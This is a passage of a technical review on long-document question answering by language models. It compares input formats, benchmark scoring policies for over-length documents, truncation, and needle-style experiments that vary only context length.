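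At 144 dots per inch, the average LongDocURL document would use roughly 260,000 tokens per question on those models, compared with about 12,500 for five page images. It is unclear whether the full PDF would then score higher than the five pages, because the caps prevented a test of how well Sonnet could use a long PDF that arrived intact.

In a second comparison, Pottanigari and colleagues at ServiceNow gave four newer models (GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite) the same questions with the document as text, as page images or as both. One set of questions came from the 101 MMLongBench-Doc documents of 50 pages or fewer. The other came from ServiceNow's own support articles, which average 5.7 pages and are full of screenshots. The scores below are averages over the four models, and the last two rows also average the two sets.

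| Whole document sent as | Text | Page images | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLongBench-Doc, up to 50 pages | 57.1% | 65.6% | 64.2% |
| Support articles, up to 50 pages | 63.0% | 69.8% | 72.3% |
| Cost per 100 questions | $1.48 | $2.78 | $3.51 |
| Seconds per question | 3.7 | 7.0 | 7.3 |

All four models scored higher with page images than with text on both sets, by 6 to 10 points on MMLongBench-Doc. In 2024, by contrast, Ma and colleagues found that most models did better with text, even text from a basic OCR program. Claude 3 Opus scored 24.5% with text and 18.1% with images, which the researchers had merged to fit its 20-image limit. Gemini 1.5 Pro received every page separately and still scored four points lower with images, so merging wasn't the only problem. Only OpenAI's models did better with images.

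Sending text along with page images can raise or lower a model's score. GPT-5.4 gained more than five points from the added text on the support articles, while Gemini 3.1 Pro lost nearly seven on MMLongBench-Doc. Since native PDF input usually sends both, a developer can't assume it will beat page images alone for a given model.

In Pottanigari and colleagues' main results, models did better with images than with text. They did worse with images on the longer documents left out of those results, because a cap of 50 images cut off the remaining pages. On MMLongBench-Doc, models given images scored about 42% on documents of 100 to 150 pages and about 39% on longer ones, while those given text stayed near 58%. If a study included these documents without mentioning the cap, readers could easily conclude that models read long documents better as text.

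The ServiceNow team used an LLM judge instead of the official scoring program, so these percentages aren't comparable with Amazon's. The agent SimpleDoc scored 72.3% on LongDocURL in its makers' own test, which used an LLM judge, but 63.4% when Ak and colleagues re-ran it with the official program. They also used a different model, so the judge may not account for the whole gap. ServiceNow's own OCR software produced the text in its test, so OCR mistakes could explain some of the advantage of images.

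### Adding parsed text to a PDF

Companies that sell parsing software argue that models do better when they get a careful transcription alongside the PDF. Reducto, one such company, tested this on the 100 GDP.pdf tasks with GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The average strict pass rate rose from 21.7% with the PDF alone to 30.7% with the PDF and Reducto's transcription. The mean rubric score rose only from 75.6% to 77.9%, and the input grew from 75,000 to 136,000 tokens per task.

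The comparison is weaker than it looks because the two sets of scores come from different judges. The figures for the PDF alone come from Surge AI's leaderboard and exactly match the averages of its published scores for the three models. Surge AI uses Gemini 3.5 Flash as its judge, while Reducto used DeepSeek V4 Pro. A judge that is slightly more lenient on one criterion per task could raise the strict pass rate a lot and the mean score only a little, which is the pattern here. The transcription may still help. Scores rose most on engineering documents, which are full of wiring diagrams and parts tables, and fell slightly on HR and real estate documents, which are often mostly prose.

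Mehta and colleagues tested an open-weight model on the same tasks by sending it the full text of each document, images of at most 16 selected pages, and a guide to the pages most likely to matter. The inputs ran from 6,000 to 240,000 tokens, within the model's 262,144-token window. This method stays under the image caps and still includes the charts needed, provided the right pages are selected. The team did not compare it with other input routes.

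### Choosing a route for each question

No single route is best for every question. Ak and colleagues calculated the score of a perfect chooser that always picked whichever of three strong systems got the question right: Sonnet as an agent, Qwen3.5-27B as an agent, and Sonnet with five retrieved pages. It would score 75.6% on MMLongBench-Doc and 78.8% on LongDocURL, about 13 points above the best single system. Some of that gain comes from chance, since three attempts at a question are more likely to include a right answer than one, even if no system is better at particular kinds of question.

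The researchers then tried to build a working method for choosing a system for each question. Sending each question to the system that did best on its type of evidence, such as tables or charts, gained less than a point, even when the correct type was supplied. A version given only the question's wording and the answer format scored lower than always using the agent, by 0.9 points on MMLongBench-Doc and 7.1 on LongDocURL.

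Pottanigari and colleagues had somewhat more success with a simpler choice, between sending text and sending images. On 19% to 25% of their questions, one format led to a right answer and the other to a wrong one. They trained a small program to predict from the question's words whether images would be needed. On documents it had not been trained on, it scored 66.2%, compared with 63.6% for always sending text and 67.7% for always sending images. The median response time was 3.1 seconds, compared with 4.4 when always sending images.

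## How benchmarks score documents that do not fit

When Anthropic's API failed to answer 736 questions about long PDFs, Ak and colleagues counted all of them as wrong. Researchers also leave such questions out, cut each document to a length that fits, or use shorter material from the start. The choice among these four policies can change a score by about 20 points.

### Dropping the questions

Schimanski and colleagues tested pdfQA on five open-weight models, all with a context window of 128,000 tokens. They chose models with equal windows so that every model would answer the same questions, and removed any question about a document whose extracted text exceeded that limit. This left 1,824 of the 2,041 human-written questions but only 970 of the 1,982 that GPT-4.1 wrote.

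The paper argues that the exclusion would, if anything, make the models look better than they are, because longer documents are harder. How much better depends on how the models would have scored on the dropped questions. On the 970 that remained, gpt-oss-120b averaged about 4.4 out of 5. If each of the 1,012 dropped questions had received the lowest mark, 1, its average would be about 2.7, and llama3-8b's would fall from about 3.5 to 2.2. The gap between the two models would also halve, because both would get the same mark on every dropped question. If gpt-oss-120b had a longer window and did as well on the dropped questions as on the half of the remaining questions with the longest documents, its average would fall only to about 4.3.

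The difficulty filter may have left pdfQA with too many over-length files. The filter kept only questions that GPT-4o-mini failed, and that model's context window is also 128,000 tokens. An easy question could have stayed in the benchmark only because its file was too long for GPT-4o-mini.

The extraction software also affects which questions get dropped. Schimanski and colleagues counted tokens in plain text extracted with PyMuPDF. In tests by Ak and colleagues on LongDocURL, text from MinerU, which keeps the layout, used about 20% more tokens. At that rate, a document of 110,000 tokens under PyMuPDF would come to about 132,000 under MinerU and be dropped.

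The tokenizer also affects which questions are left for testing. In *Randomized YaRN Improves Length Generalization for Long-Context Reasoning*, Mehta, Yin and Durrett (2026) tested a way of training models to handle texts longer than their training examples. They dropped LongBench v2 questions above 128,000 tokens, used those of up to 32,000 for training, and removed types of task that were rare in the training questions. Of the benchmark's 503 questions, 131 remained for testing Qwen2.5-7B and 138 for Olmo3-7B. The numbers differ because the researchers measured length with each model's own tokenizer. For this reason, they compared training methods within each model but did not compare the two models.

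Improvements on test sets this small are hard to trust. The new method scored 1.5 points higher than the best alternative on Qwen2.5-7B, a difference of two questions, and 4.4 points higher on Olmo3-7B, a difference of six.

### Cutting the document

In *Gated Differentiable Working Memory for Long-Context Language Modeling*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) used LongBench v2 to test a method that adjusts a small set of a model's parameters to each document before the model answers. They set a maximum of 32,000 tokens and truncated longer inputs instead of dropping them, following what they describe as the benchmark's recommended procedure.

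At three-quarters of a word per token, 32,000 tokens are about 24,000 words. The table compares that with the median input length in each of the benchmark's six categories.

| Type of input | Questions | Median words | Share of the median input that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single documents | 175 | 51,000 | 47% |
| Several documents | 125 | 34,000 | 71% |
| Long sets of examples to learn from | 81 | 71,000 | 34% |
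| Chat histories | 39 | 25,000 | 96% |
| Code repositories | 50 | 167,000 | 14% |
| Structured data, such as tables | 33 | 49,000 | 49% |

Truncation therefore affected about half or more of the questions in every category. For code and tables, the share of questions whose documents fit is probably lower than shown, since both tend to use more tokens per word than prose.

Mei and colleagues report that their method improved an 8-billion-parameter model's results by 5.5% on code repositories and 6.2% on questions about several documents. The comparison is fair because every method had the same length limit. But the model never received most of a typical repository, so its accuracy is weak evidence of how well it would answer questions about a whole one.

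Some benchmarks do not specify which part of the input they cut, though this can decide whether a question is answerable. Cutting the end of an annual report removes the notes to the accounts, and cutting the beginning of a contract removes the definitions. Cutting the middle keeps the beginning and the end but may remove the clause that a question is about. If the question comes after the document, cutting the end of the prompt can remove the question itself.

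The effect of truncation on scores also depends on the answer format. Suppose a benchmark has four-option questions, half of them about documents that exceed a model's window, and the model gets 50% right when a document fits. The model scores 50% if the researchers drop the over-length half, and 25% if they count that half as wrong. If they truncate the documents and the model has to guess whenever one was cut, it scores 37.5%. With open questions, guessing would rarely help, so the truncated score would be closer to 25%.

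### Counting failures as zero

Ak and colleagues published both their overall scores and the number of failed requests, so a reader can calculate what the scores would be without the failures:

score on completed requests = overall score × all questions / completed requests

For raw PDFs on LongDocURL, this gives 0.414 × 2,325 / 1,589 = 0.606. The table applies the same calculation to the other runs with many failures.

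| Run | Failed requests | Failures count as zero | Failures left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw PDF, Claude Sonnet 4.5, LongDocURL | 736 of 2,325 | 41.4% | 60.6% |
| Full text, Qwen3.5-4B, LongDocURL | 895 of 2,325 | 35.3% | 57.4% |
| Full text, Qwen3.5-9B, LongDocURL | 895 of 2,325 | 35.9% | 58.4% |
| Full text, Qwen3.5-27B, LongDocURL | 895 of 2,325 | 36.2% | 58.9% |
| Full text, Qwen3.5-27B, MMLongBench-Doc | 111 of 1,082 | 45.1% | 50.3% |

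The way failures are scored can also change the order of the models. On MMLongBench-Doc, Sonnet scored 48.0% with the same kind of text and had no such failures. Qwen3.5-27B is about three points behind Sonnet when failures count as zero and about two points ahead when they are left out. Both gaps are within the noise.

The last column can't be compared with scores on the full set of questions, because the completed requests involved shorter documents on average. PDFs of 50 to 75 pages account for about 41% of LongDocURL's questions but about 55% of the completed requests, because only 8% of their requests failed. PDFs of 125 to 150 pages account for about 13% of the questions but 6% of the completed requests. The raw PDF's 60.6% is higher than the 58.2% that Sonnet scored with the full text of the documents, but this doesn't show that raw PDFs work better.

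The token counts for the Qwen runs show the same bias. On MMLongBench-Doc, where the two smaller Qwen models had no such failures, the documents averaged 22,000 tokens for Qwen and 27,000 for Sonnet. At that ratio, LongDocURL documents should average about 50,000 tokens for Qwen, but the completed requests averaged 41,000.

Comparing routes within one length group removes most of this bias. Among PDFs of 125 to 150 pages, the raw PDF did worst even with failed requests excluded. Sonnet scored 46.7% with the raw PDF, 55.3% with the full text and 62.9% with five retrieved pages. Among PDFs of 50 to 75 pages, it scored 62.4% with the raw PDF, 59.3% with the full text and 64.3% with the retrieved pages. Even this comparison may favor the raw PDF, since the long files that got through were probably the ones with less on each page.

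Based on the same figures, the rise in failed requests accounts for between 28 and 37 points of the raw PDF's 42.6-point drop, depending on whether it is counted after or before the fall in accuracy on completed requests. The longest group scored 14.8%. It would have scored 43.0% if the failure rate had stayed at 8% and only accuracy had fallen, and 20.0% if accuracy had stayed the same and only the failure rate had risen to 68%.

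A score of zero also doesn't show what failed. Sonnet received the text of the same LongDocURL documents with at most 38 failures, so the documents' length didn't make the Qwen models' 895 failures unavoidable. A likely cause is a limit on the researchers' own machines. On a different server, the score might be closer to 58% than to 36%.

When few requests fail, researchers can avoid deciding how to score failures by comparing systems only on the questions that all of them answered. Ak and colleagues did this with four systems in a study of how to choose a system for each question. All four answered 2,287 of LongDocURL's 2,325 questions, and restricting the comparison to those questions raised the best system's score by only 0.2 points. Adding the raw PDF to the comparison would have removed at least 736 questions, most of them about the longer documents.

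### Shortening the material in advance

Researchers can also shorten documents before giving them to any model, as Deng and colleagues did with their 30-page excerpts from LongDocURL. No excerpt exceeded a limit, but choosing the pages required knowing where the answer was, which users usually don't know when they ask a question.

Another way to make a document fit is to keep every page and lower its resolution. When Ak and colleagues sent whole documents as images, they limited pages to 1,024 pixels on the longer side, which cut a page from about 1,800 tokens to 760. They measured the effect of this limit separately, on five retrieved pages. Sonnet's score fell from 50.8% to 48.4%, which is within the noise, so moderate shrinking seems to lower scores only slightly.

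A benchmark can also use short material. For *ProfBench* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2025), 38 professionals wrote 80 tasks of the kind they might give a junior colleague, such as writing a memo on how a vaccine fund raised money from investors. Each task comes with documents for the model to base its report on. Across the 40 tasks used for testing, the input averaged 6,086 tokens for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 51,044 for Claude Sonnet 4.

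That eightfold difference comes mostly from how many tokens each provider counts per page. If the files were sent as PDFs, Google's rate of 258 tokens per page gives about 24 pages per task, and the 2,050 tokens per page measured for Claude Sonnet 4.5 gives about 25. Files of that length are far below every current page limit, and all of the tested models could read them whole.

GPT-5 had the best score on ProfBench, 65.9% of the available marks. It did about as well on criteria that required finding information in the documents (64.4%) as on those that required reasoning (66.2%). The score for finding information might be lower if the model had to find the same facts in full-length sources. ProfBench tests professional work with a short file, so its scores are a poor guide to how a model would handle a 192-page annual report.

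### What each policy measures

Someone choosing a product for long PDFs needs to know what share of all questions it will answer correctly, including those for which it returns nothing. Counting failures as zero measures this, but only under the limits in force during the test. Anthropic has since raised its page limit, so the 41.4% no longer predicts what a user would get today. This scoring also treats a refusal the same as a wrong answer. A user can respond to an error message by splitting the file or trying another product, but may copy a wrong figure into a report.

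Dropping over-length documents is better suited to measuring how well a model reads what it receives, but the results apply only to documents short enough to be kept. The pdfQA results therefore cover no documents above 128,000 tokens, which excludes the average annual report in DocBench.

When a benchmark truncates documents that do not fit, the score depends both on how well the model reads and on how often truncation removed the evidence. Readers cannot separate these effects from the score alone. The score is most useful to someone whose own software truncates documents by the same rule.

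Benchmarks that shorten documents in advance measure how well a model works once somebody has selected the right pages. Their scores are useful to a lawyer who sends only the relevant clauses, but they overstate how well the model will do with a whole contract.

### What a benchmark report should disclose

A benchmark report should give the number of failed requests for each system, broken down by document length. It should also count documents that were processed in degraded form, such as the LongDocURL files whose page images were probably too small for Sonnet to read. Reporting tokens per page by document length would reveal these cases.

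Scores by length can show readers how systems perform on documents like their own, but only if the report also gives the number of documents in each length group. On MMLongBench-Doc, four of the eight systems that Ak and colleagues compared by length scored 80% on documents of more than 200 pages, higher than any of them scored on documents of 11 to 50 pages, but the group of documents over 200 pages contains only one document.

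Researchers who truncate documents should state the limit, which part they cut, and how many questions this affected. They should also name the tokenizer and the extraction software, since both affect which documents exceed the limit.

The report should also state the input route, the date of the test, and any limits imposed by the provider or the researchers' own servers. It should note any unfinished runs too. Ak and colleagues left one cell of their results table blank because they could not prepare all the page images of LongDocURL's longest documents for Qwen3.5-27B. Under their rule for failed requests, those documents would have scored zero.

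The most useful disclosure is a file that lists, for each question, the document's length, the answer's score, and whether the request failed or the document was truncated. Readers could then calculate the overall score with failures counted as zero or left out, and compare two systems on the same questions.

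## Experiments in which only the length changes

In benchmarks of real documents, length and difficulty tend to vary together, as they probably do in pdfQA. To separate them, researchers ask the same question several times with the same evidence and change only the amount of surrounding text, called filler.

Dhara and Sheth (2026), in *Context-Length Robustness in Question Answering Models*, express the result as a drop in accuracy between a shorter length L1 and a longer length L2:

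drop = accuracy at L1 − accuracy at L2

Both accuracies come from the same questions, so harder questions can't cause the drop. Some synthetic tests don't keep difficulty constant as length grows. In OpenAI's Graphwalks, a model traces paths through a list of links, and a longer input means a bigger network to search, which makes the task itself harder.

Even with the question fixed, the experimenter has to decide where to put the evidence, how much the filler should resemble it, and how closely the question's wording should match it. Each choice can affect the scores.

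### The needle test and the lost middle

Greg Kamradt published the best-known experiment of this kind in 2023. In his *needle test*, he hid one sentence (the needle) in a long text on other subjects (the haystack, made of essays by the investor Paul Graham) and asked the model about it. Software can generate such a test at any length, and later benchmarks such as RULER do this with several kinds of task. Models soon scored close to 100% on the needle test, partly because the question usually repeats words from the needle, so a model can find the sentence by matching words.

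*Lost in the Middle* (2023), by Nelson Liu and colleagues, found that the models it tested used evidence best when it was near the beginning or end of the input and worst when it was in the middle. Later studies disagree about whether this still happens. *∞Bench* (2024), a benchmark whose inputs average more than 100,000 tokens, found no such effect, although scores fell sharply as inputs grew longer. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) placed needles at 11 depths and found no notable difference between depths.

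Verma, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) also found evidence in *SynthDocBench* that models do worse on material in the middle of a document. They generated 200 reports full of charts, gave models the pages as images, and grouped 597 chart questions by whether the chart came early, in the middle or late in the report.

| Model | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.8% | 71.7% | 78.4% |
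| Qwen3.5-VL-122B | 82.0% | 63.5% | 66.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 67.4% | 57.8% | 69.3% |
| GPT-4o | 48.9% | 44.3% | 44.3% |
| InternVL3-78B | 45.1% | 46.0% | 45.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 44.0% | 41.9% | 46.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 41.8% | 34.2% | 30.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 17.4% | 13.5% | 18.8% |

Five of the eight models scored lowest in the middle third. (The count is five of six in the paper's abstract and four of six in its conclusion.) Each third has 176 to 237 questions, so differences of less than about nine points could easily be chance. Only the two larger Qwen models dropped by more than that from the first third to the middle, and Qwen3-VL-235B barely did. Claude's scores instead fell from beginning to end.

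The comparison also doesn't isolate position, because each third has its own questions. The table would look the same if the middle charts were just harder to read. A stricter test would move the same chart to different places in the same report.

SynthDocBench is weaker evidence about the effect of length. Its abstract reports that performance declines sharply with document length, but its introduction and conclusion describe a decline with the complexity of the evidence and the reasoning. The reports run from 24 to 91 pages but from about 17,400 to 25,100 words, so the amount of text varies much less than the page count.

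The number of pages per image affected Gemini's score much more than position did. Gemini scored 36.9% overall when every page was a separate image and 79.2% when each image held ten pages. Verma and colleagues conclude that the model needs to see several pages together. A limit on the number of images might produce the same pattern, as it did in the tests by Ak and colleagues, though GPT-4o's score hardly changed.

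### Context Rot

The Chroma report is the most detailed study of how the filler and the wording of the evidence affect the needle test. Chroma makes a database used for retrieval, so it has a commercial interest in showing that long inputs work badly. It published its code so that others can repeat the tests.

Chroma tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and Qwen3. For each combination of needle and haystack, it used eight input lengths, up to each model's maximum window, and 11 needle positions. This gave 88 prompts per combination and 194,480 requests in total. GPT-4.1 marked the answers. Chroma published most of the results as charts, which show the direction of an effect better than its size.

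The first experiment varied how closely the needle matched the question. One question asked for the best writing advice the author had received from a college classmate. Chroma wrote eight needles that answered it, some in nearly the same words and others much more loosely. It measured the match with embedding models, which turn a sentence into a list of numbers so that software can compare meanings. The similarity scores ranged from 0.445 to 0.775 for this question and from 0.521 to 0.829 for a second one, about research papers.

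At short lengths, the better models found even the needles that were worded differently from the question. As the filler grew, accuracy fell faster on those needles than on the ones worded like the question. The needle and question were the same at every length, so their difficulty can't explain the decline. The differently worded needles are closer to ordinary use, because someone asking about a contract often uses different words from the lawyer who drafted it.

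In the second experiment, Chroma took a needle that models usually found and wrote four distractors, which were similar sentences, such as one about advice from a professor instead of a classmate. A single distractor lowered scores, and four lowered them further. The effect grew with input length, and some distractors lowered scores more than others. Claude models tended to respond that they couldn't find an answer, while GPT models more often gave a confident wrong one.

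An annual report is full of natural distractors. It may give revenue for this year, last year, each division and the whole group in nearly identical sentences. Adding a few hundred pages of it to a prompt therefore adds distractors as well as length.

Chroma then changed the haystack. Needles about research papers were easier to find among Graham's essays than needles about writing were, which suggests that a needle on the same subject as its surroundings is harder to spot. Among research papers, however, the two kinds of needle did about equally well. Chroma also shuffled the haystack's sentences into random order, and all 18 models did better on the shuffled text than on the coherent essays. Chroma expected the opposite, because an out-of-place sentence should stand out more in an orderly essay, and has no explanation for the result.

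These results mean that no filler is neutral. Two researchers could use the same needle, question and lengths and still get different curves because one of them shuffled the filler. Chroma cites a similar finding from Latent List, a test in which a model follows a series of operations on a Python list. Padding the input with operations that cancel each other out hurt performance more than padding it with commands that only print something.

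The experiment closest to a real task used LongMemEval, a set of questions about long chat histories. Chroma asked models 306 questions twice, once with the full history (about 113,000 tokens) and once with only the relevant parts (about 300 tokens). Every model did better with the short version. Reasoning raised scores on both versions but didn't close the gap. Claude models had the largest gap, mostly because they declined to answer. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4 replied that the history didn't give the dates of two events, although it did.

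Pottanigari and colleagues, by contrast, found almost no difference between giving models the evidence pages and giving them whole PDFs. Their documents had at most 50 pages and far fewer tokens of text than LongMemEval's histories, and their models were newer. Either difference could explain the better result.

Chroma also asked models to copy a sequence in which one word repeats between 25 and 10,000 times, with a single different word somewhere in it. Copying got worse as the sequence grew, and models placed the odd word correctly most often when it came early. This test is weaker evidence about reading, because the answer grows with the input and a model can lose its place while generating it.

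### Evidence that shares no words with the question

NoLiMa (2025), a needle test by Ali Modarressi and colleagues, goes further than Chroma's loosely worded needles by removing nearly all the words that the question and needle share. One question is which character has been to Helsinki. In the needle, Yuki lives next to the Kiasma museum, so the model has to recall that the museum is in Helsinki.

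Chroma objects that 72.4% of NoLiMa's question and needle pairs require outside knowledge of this kind, so the test measures knowledge as well as reading. This is a fair criticism of a single NoLiMa score, but it matters less when comparing scores at two lengths, because a model's knowledge of where the museum is stays the same from 4,000 tokens to 128,000.

In *UNREAL*, Kinderman, Hoffer and colleagues (2026) ran NoLiMa on Nemotron-3-Nano, an open-weight model from NVIDIA, at lengths from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens. Most of the researchers work at NVIDIA. At 128,000 tokens, the model got 1.0% of the questions right. The researchers then split the text into passages of about 140 tokens, ranked them using the model's own internal representations, and gave the same model only the top ones. Accuracy rose to 24.83%.

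Both runs used the same model and questions, so the gain must have come from removing filler. But three-quarters of the answers were still wrong, either because the ranking missed the needle or because the model failed to make the connection. Giving the model more passages raised accuracy at first and then lowered it, since each extra passage may contain the evidence but may also distract the model. Ak and colleagues found a similar peak at around ten retrieved pages.

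Selecting passages helped much less on LV-Eval, a benchmark with more conventional questions. At 256,000 words, the average F1 score (word overlap with the reference answer) was 49.97% with the full text and 54.66% with selected passages. For questions like LV-Eval's, sending a whole document would lower scores far less than the NoLiMa figures suggest.

### From 256 tokens to 100 million

Length can matter even in texts only a few pages long. Dhara and Sheth tested GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini on 200 questions from each of two older datasets. SQuAD questions can be answered from a single passage, while HotpotQA questions require combining facts from several. For each question, they kept up to 256 tokens of text around the answer and put unrelated passages from the same dataset in front of it until the total reached 512, 1,024 or 2,048 tokens.

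| Model and dataset | 256 tokens | 512 | 1,024 | 2,048 | Drop, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, SQuAD | 63.5% | 59.0% | 59.5% | 57.0% | 6.5 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, SQuAD | 54.5% | 54.5% | 55.5% | 52.0% | 2.5 |
| GPT-4.1, HotpotQA | 57.5% | 40.5% | 33.0% | 30.5% | 27.0 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, HotpotQA | 50.5% | 32.0% | 26.0% | 26.0% | 24.5 |

According to the abstract, the drop on HotpotQA was nearly twice the drop on SQuAD, but by the paper's own figures it was about four times as large for GPT-4.1 and ten times as large for GPT-4.1 mini.

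Dhara and Sheth offer a simple model of why this happens. A language model distributes its attention over all the tokens in its input. If it did so evenly, the evidence would get a share equal to its share of the tokens:

share = tokens of evidence / total tokens

At 2,048 tokens, a 256-token passage would get an eighth of the attention. The researchers suggest that if a question needs k separate steps, the chance of success is roughly proportional to that share raised to the power k, which would be 1/64 for two steps. This would explain why scores drop more on HotpotQA.

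The formula's predictions are far too pessimistic, though. GPT-4.1's accuracy should have fallen from 63.5% to about 8% on SQuAD, and from 57.5% to about 1% on HotpotQA with two steps. It fell only to 57.0% and 30.5%, so the model must have been concentrating on the relevant text. The researchers call their formula a crude approximation.

The HotpotQA drop may also exaggerate the effect of length. The researchers kept only one window of text, even though the questions need facts from several passages, so some of the evidence was probably missing at every length. At 256 tokens, a model can often guess the answer from the few names mentioned. Each added passage brings more names, so part of the drop may come from fewer lucky guesses.

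The evidence also always came last, so its position never varied. SQuAD avoids the problem of missing evidence, and its drops are small.

Kinderman and colleagues also ran the test with the widest range of lengths, from 8,000 to 100 million tokens. They took 500 questions from each of four datasets, including HotpotQA, and padded the evidence with random Wikipedia passages to ten different lengths. They first removed every passage that served as evidence for any of the 2,000 questions, so that the filler couldn't contain a second copy of an answer.

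The design also controls for position. The software chose a random depth for each evidence passage and kept that depth at every length. A passage 30% of the way through the text was at about token 2,400 in the 8,000-token version and about token 300,000 in the million-token version. The distance between the evidence and the end of the text still grows with length, which no test of this kind can avoid.

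Accuracy with the full text fell sharply as length increased, and the researchers stopped testing the full text at lengths that required too much computation. Selecting passages first worked much better on the longer texts, and their own method consistently did better than the other search methods they tried. They published these results only as a chart.

A separate test on three of the same datasets shows how far such scores can fall. The researchers gave another NVIDIA model, Nemotron-3.5-Lightning, either only the evidence passages or no passages.

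| Dataset | Evidence passages only | No passages |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 64.3% | 28.5% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 57.5% | 29.9% |
| MuSiQue | 47.5% | 6.8% |

A model that scores 30% on HotpotQA with a million tokens of text is doing hardly better than it would with no document. On MuSiQue, a score of 30% would mean it was still using much of the evidence. Researchers who publish a length curve should therefore also publish these two reference scores.

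### Real documents at standard lengths

Random Wikipedia passages are easier to tell apart than the pages of one company's report. MMLongBench uses real documents instead and provides its tasks at five standard lengths from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, counting both images and text. It is a different benchmark from MMLongBench-Doc, but its document tasks include questions from that benchmark, as well as from LongDocURL and SlideVQA, a set of questions about slide decks.

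*Training Long-Context Vision-Language Models Effectively with Generalization Beyond 128K Context* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) used MMLongBench to measure how well Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open-weight model with an original window of 32,000 tokens, could learn to read longer inputs. The table gives the model's scores at two longer lengths before and after further training on questions about long documents.

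| Documents from | Before, 64,000 tokens | Before, 128,000 | After, 64,000 | After, 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLongBench-Doc | 32.2% | 27.0% | 36.0% | 34.2% |
| LongDocURL | 49.6% | 51.9% | 62.7% | 56.3% |
| SlideVQA | 75.0% | 68.0% | 80.0% | 77.0% |
| Average | 52.2% | 48.9% | 59.6% | 55.8% |

Training raised the average score by about seven points at both lengths, but the drop from the shorter length to the longer one stayed roughly the same, at 3.3 points before training and 3.7 after. Drops this size are hard to distinguish from noise. The untrained model did slightly better on LongDocURL at the longer length, and the SlideVQA scores are all whole percentages, which suggests that test used only about 100 questions. Doubling the length seems to have lowered this model's scores by a few points at most, much less than the needle experiments with distractors or unfamiliar wording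 might suggest.

The researchers also found that training on a mixture of lengths worked better than concentrating on examples close to 128,000 tokens. They take this to mean that a model has to learn to find information at any length and position, and that training at one target length teaches this poorly.

### Equal length, unequal difficulty

*Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (Jain and Velingker, 2026) reverses the usual design by keeping the length fixed and changing everything else. In the basic task, the model has to find five neighbouring strings that are in alphabetical order in a list of about 26,000 random eight-letter strings, roughly 128,000 tokens.

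In a harder version, the researchers added eight decoys, which are runs of five strings with a single pair out of order. They either scattered the decoys through the list or grouped them next to the right answer. In another version, the model has to find the longest ordered run without being told to look for five strings. The table gives accuracy on 100 lists per version, for models using high reasoning effort.

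| Task | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the ordered run of five | 97% | 62% | 43% |
| The same, with eight scattered decoys | 1% | 0% | 2% |
| The same, with the decoys beside the answer | 98% | 70% | 64% |
| Find the longest ordered run | 23% | 12% | 2% |

Eight decoys make up about 40 of the 26,000 strings, so they hardly change the length. They reduced Claude's accuracy from 97% to 1% when scattered but did no harm when grouped. Jain and Velingker suggest that the grouped decoys form a distinctive region, which the model can find and then check closely. Feng and colleagues saw something similar in real PDFs, where accuracy fell when the pages with evidence were far apart.

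The number of items to check also matters. With shorter strings, 60,000 fitted into the same 128,000 tokens, and GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 92% to 10%. A table of figures in a real document could pose a similar problem if it contains more entries than the same number of tokens of prose.

GPT-5.4 scored 92% when it could use up to 128,000 output tokens, whereas the 62% in the table comes from a run with a limit of 16,000. Running out of output tokens was the main cause of failure across the models. The scores in the table therefore partly measure how much reasoning the researchers allowed, and a user who sets a higher output limit might get better results.

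The study is strong evidence that token count alone is a poor guide to difficulty. It is weaker evidence for another of the researchers' conclusions, that the decoys do so much harm because the context is long. All the synthetic lists were about 128,000 tokens long, so the study doesn't show how the same eight decoys would affect a list of 5,000 tokens.

### More pages per call, more tokens per prompt

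*Dr.DocBench* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested how the number of pages sent at once affects transcription, in which a model converts page images to text. Models received between 1 and 15 pages of legal and medical books per call. Anyone who uses a language model as the parser in a parse-then-read system also has to choose how many pages to send at once.

The reading-order score is an edit distance, the share of changes needed to turn the model's sequence of text blocks into the correct one. A score of 0 is perfect, and 1 means nothing matches.

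| Model | Reading-order error, 1 page per call | 15 pages per call |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.24 | 0.69 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.24 | 0.51 |
| GPT-4o | 0.38 | 0.85 |

On the legal books alone, Claude's error rose from 0.077 to 0.694. Errors in the text itself grew less, from 0.220 to 0.365 for Claude. GPT-5.5 and Gemini produced slightly better text with two pages per call than with one, perhaps because some sentences run across a page break. Yang and colleagues used two pages per call in their main tests. Formula accuracy did not decline steadily, probably because a formula rarely depends on anything elsewhere on the page.

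These figures support sending a parser one or two pages at a time, but they don't isolate the effect of length. A model parsing 15 pages has to order about 15 times as many blocks as it would for one page, and generate a much longer output. Answering a question about a single clause requires neither, so accuracy could fall much less over the same 15 pages.

In the second experiment, *MemoryDocDataSet* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 160 questions about court opinions and invented conversations among people discussing them. The questions often require both sources. The model answered them with the input cut to 4,096 tokens, with the input cut to 60,000 tokens, and with ten passages found by a search.

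| Input | F1 | Unanswerable or misleading questions declined |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 tokens | 0.317 | 30 of 32 |
| 60,000 tokens | 0.323 | 27 of 32 |
| Ten retrieved passages | 0.358 | 31 of 32 |

Fifteen times as much text raised F1 by only 0.006. Xie and colleagues conclude that a larger window is no substitute for retrieval. They also link the small gain to the lost-in-the-middle effect, but their experiment can't support this because they didn't vary the position of the evidence.

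Truncation is another possible cause. Every question comes with three to five documents of 20,000 to 50,000 tokens each, plus conversations, so the complete material always exceeds 60,000 tokens. The paper calls this version the full context, but it probably left out more than half of the material in a typical case, so some of the evidence may never have reached the model.

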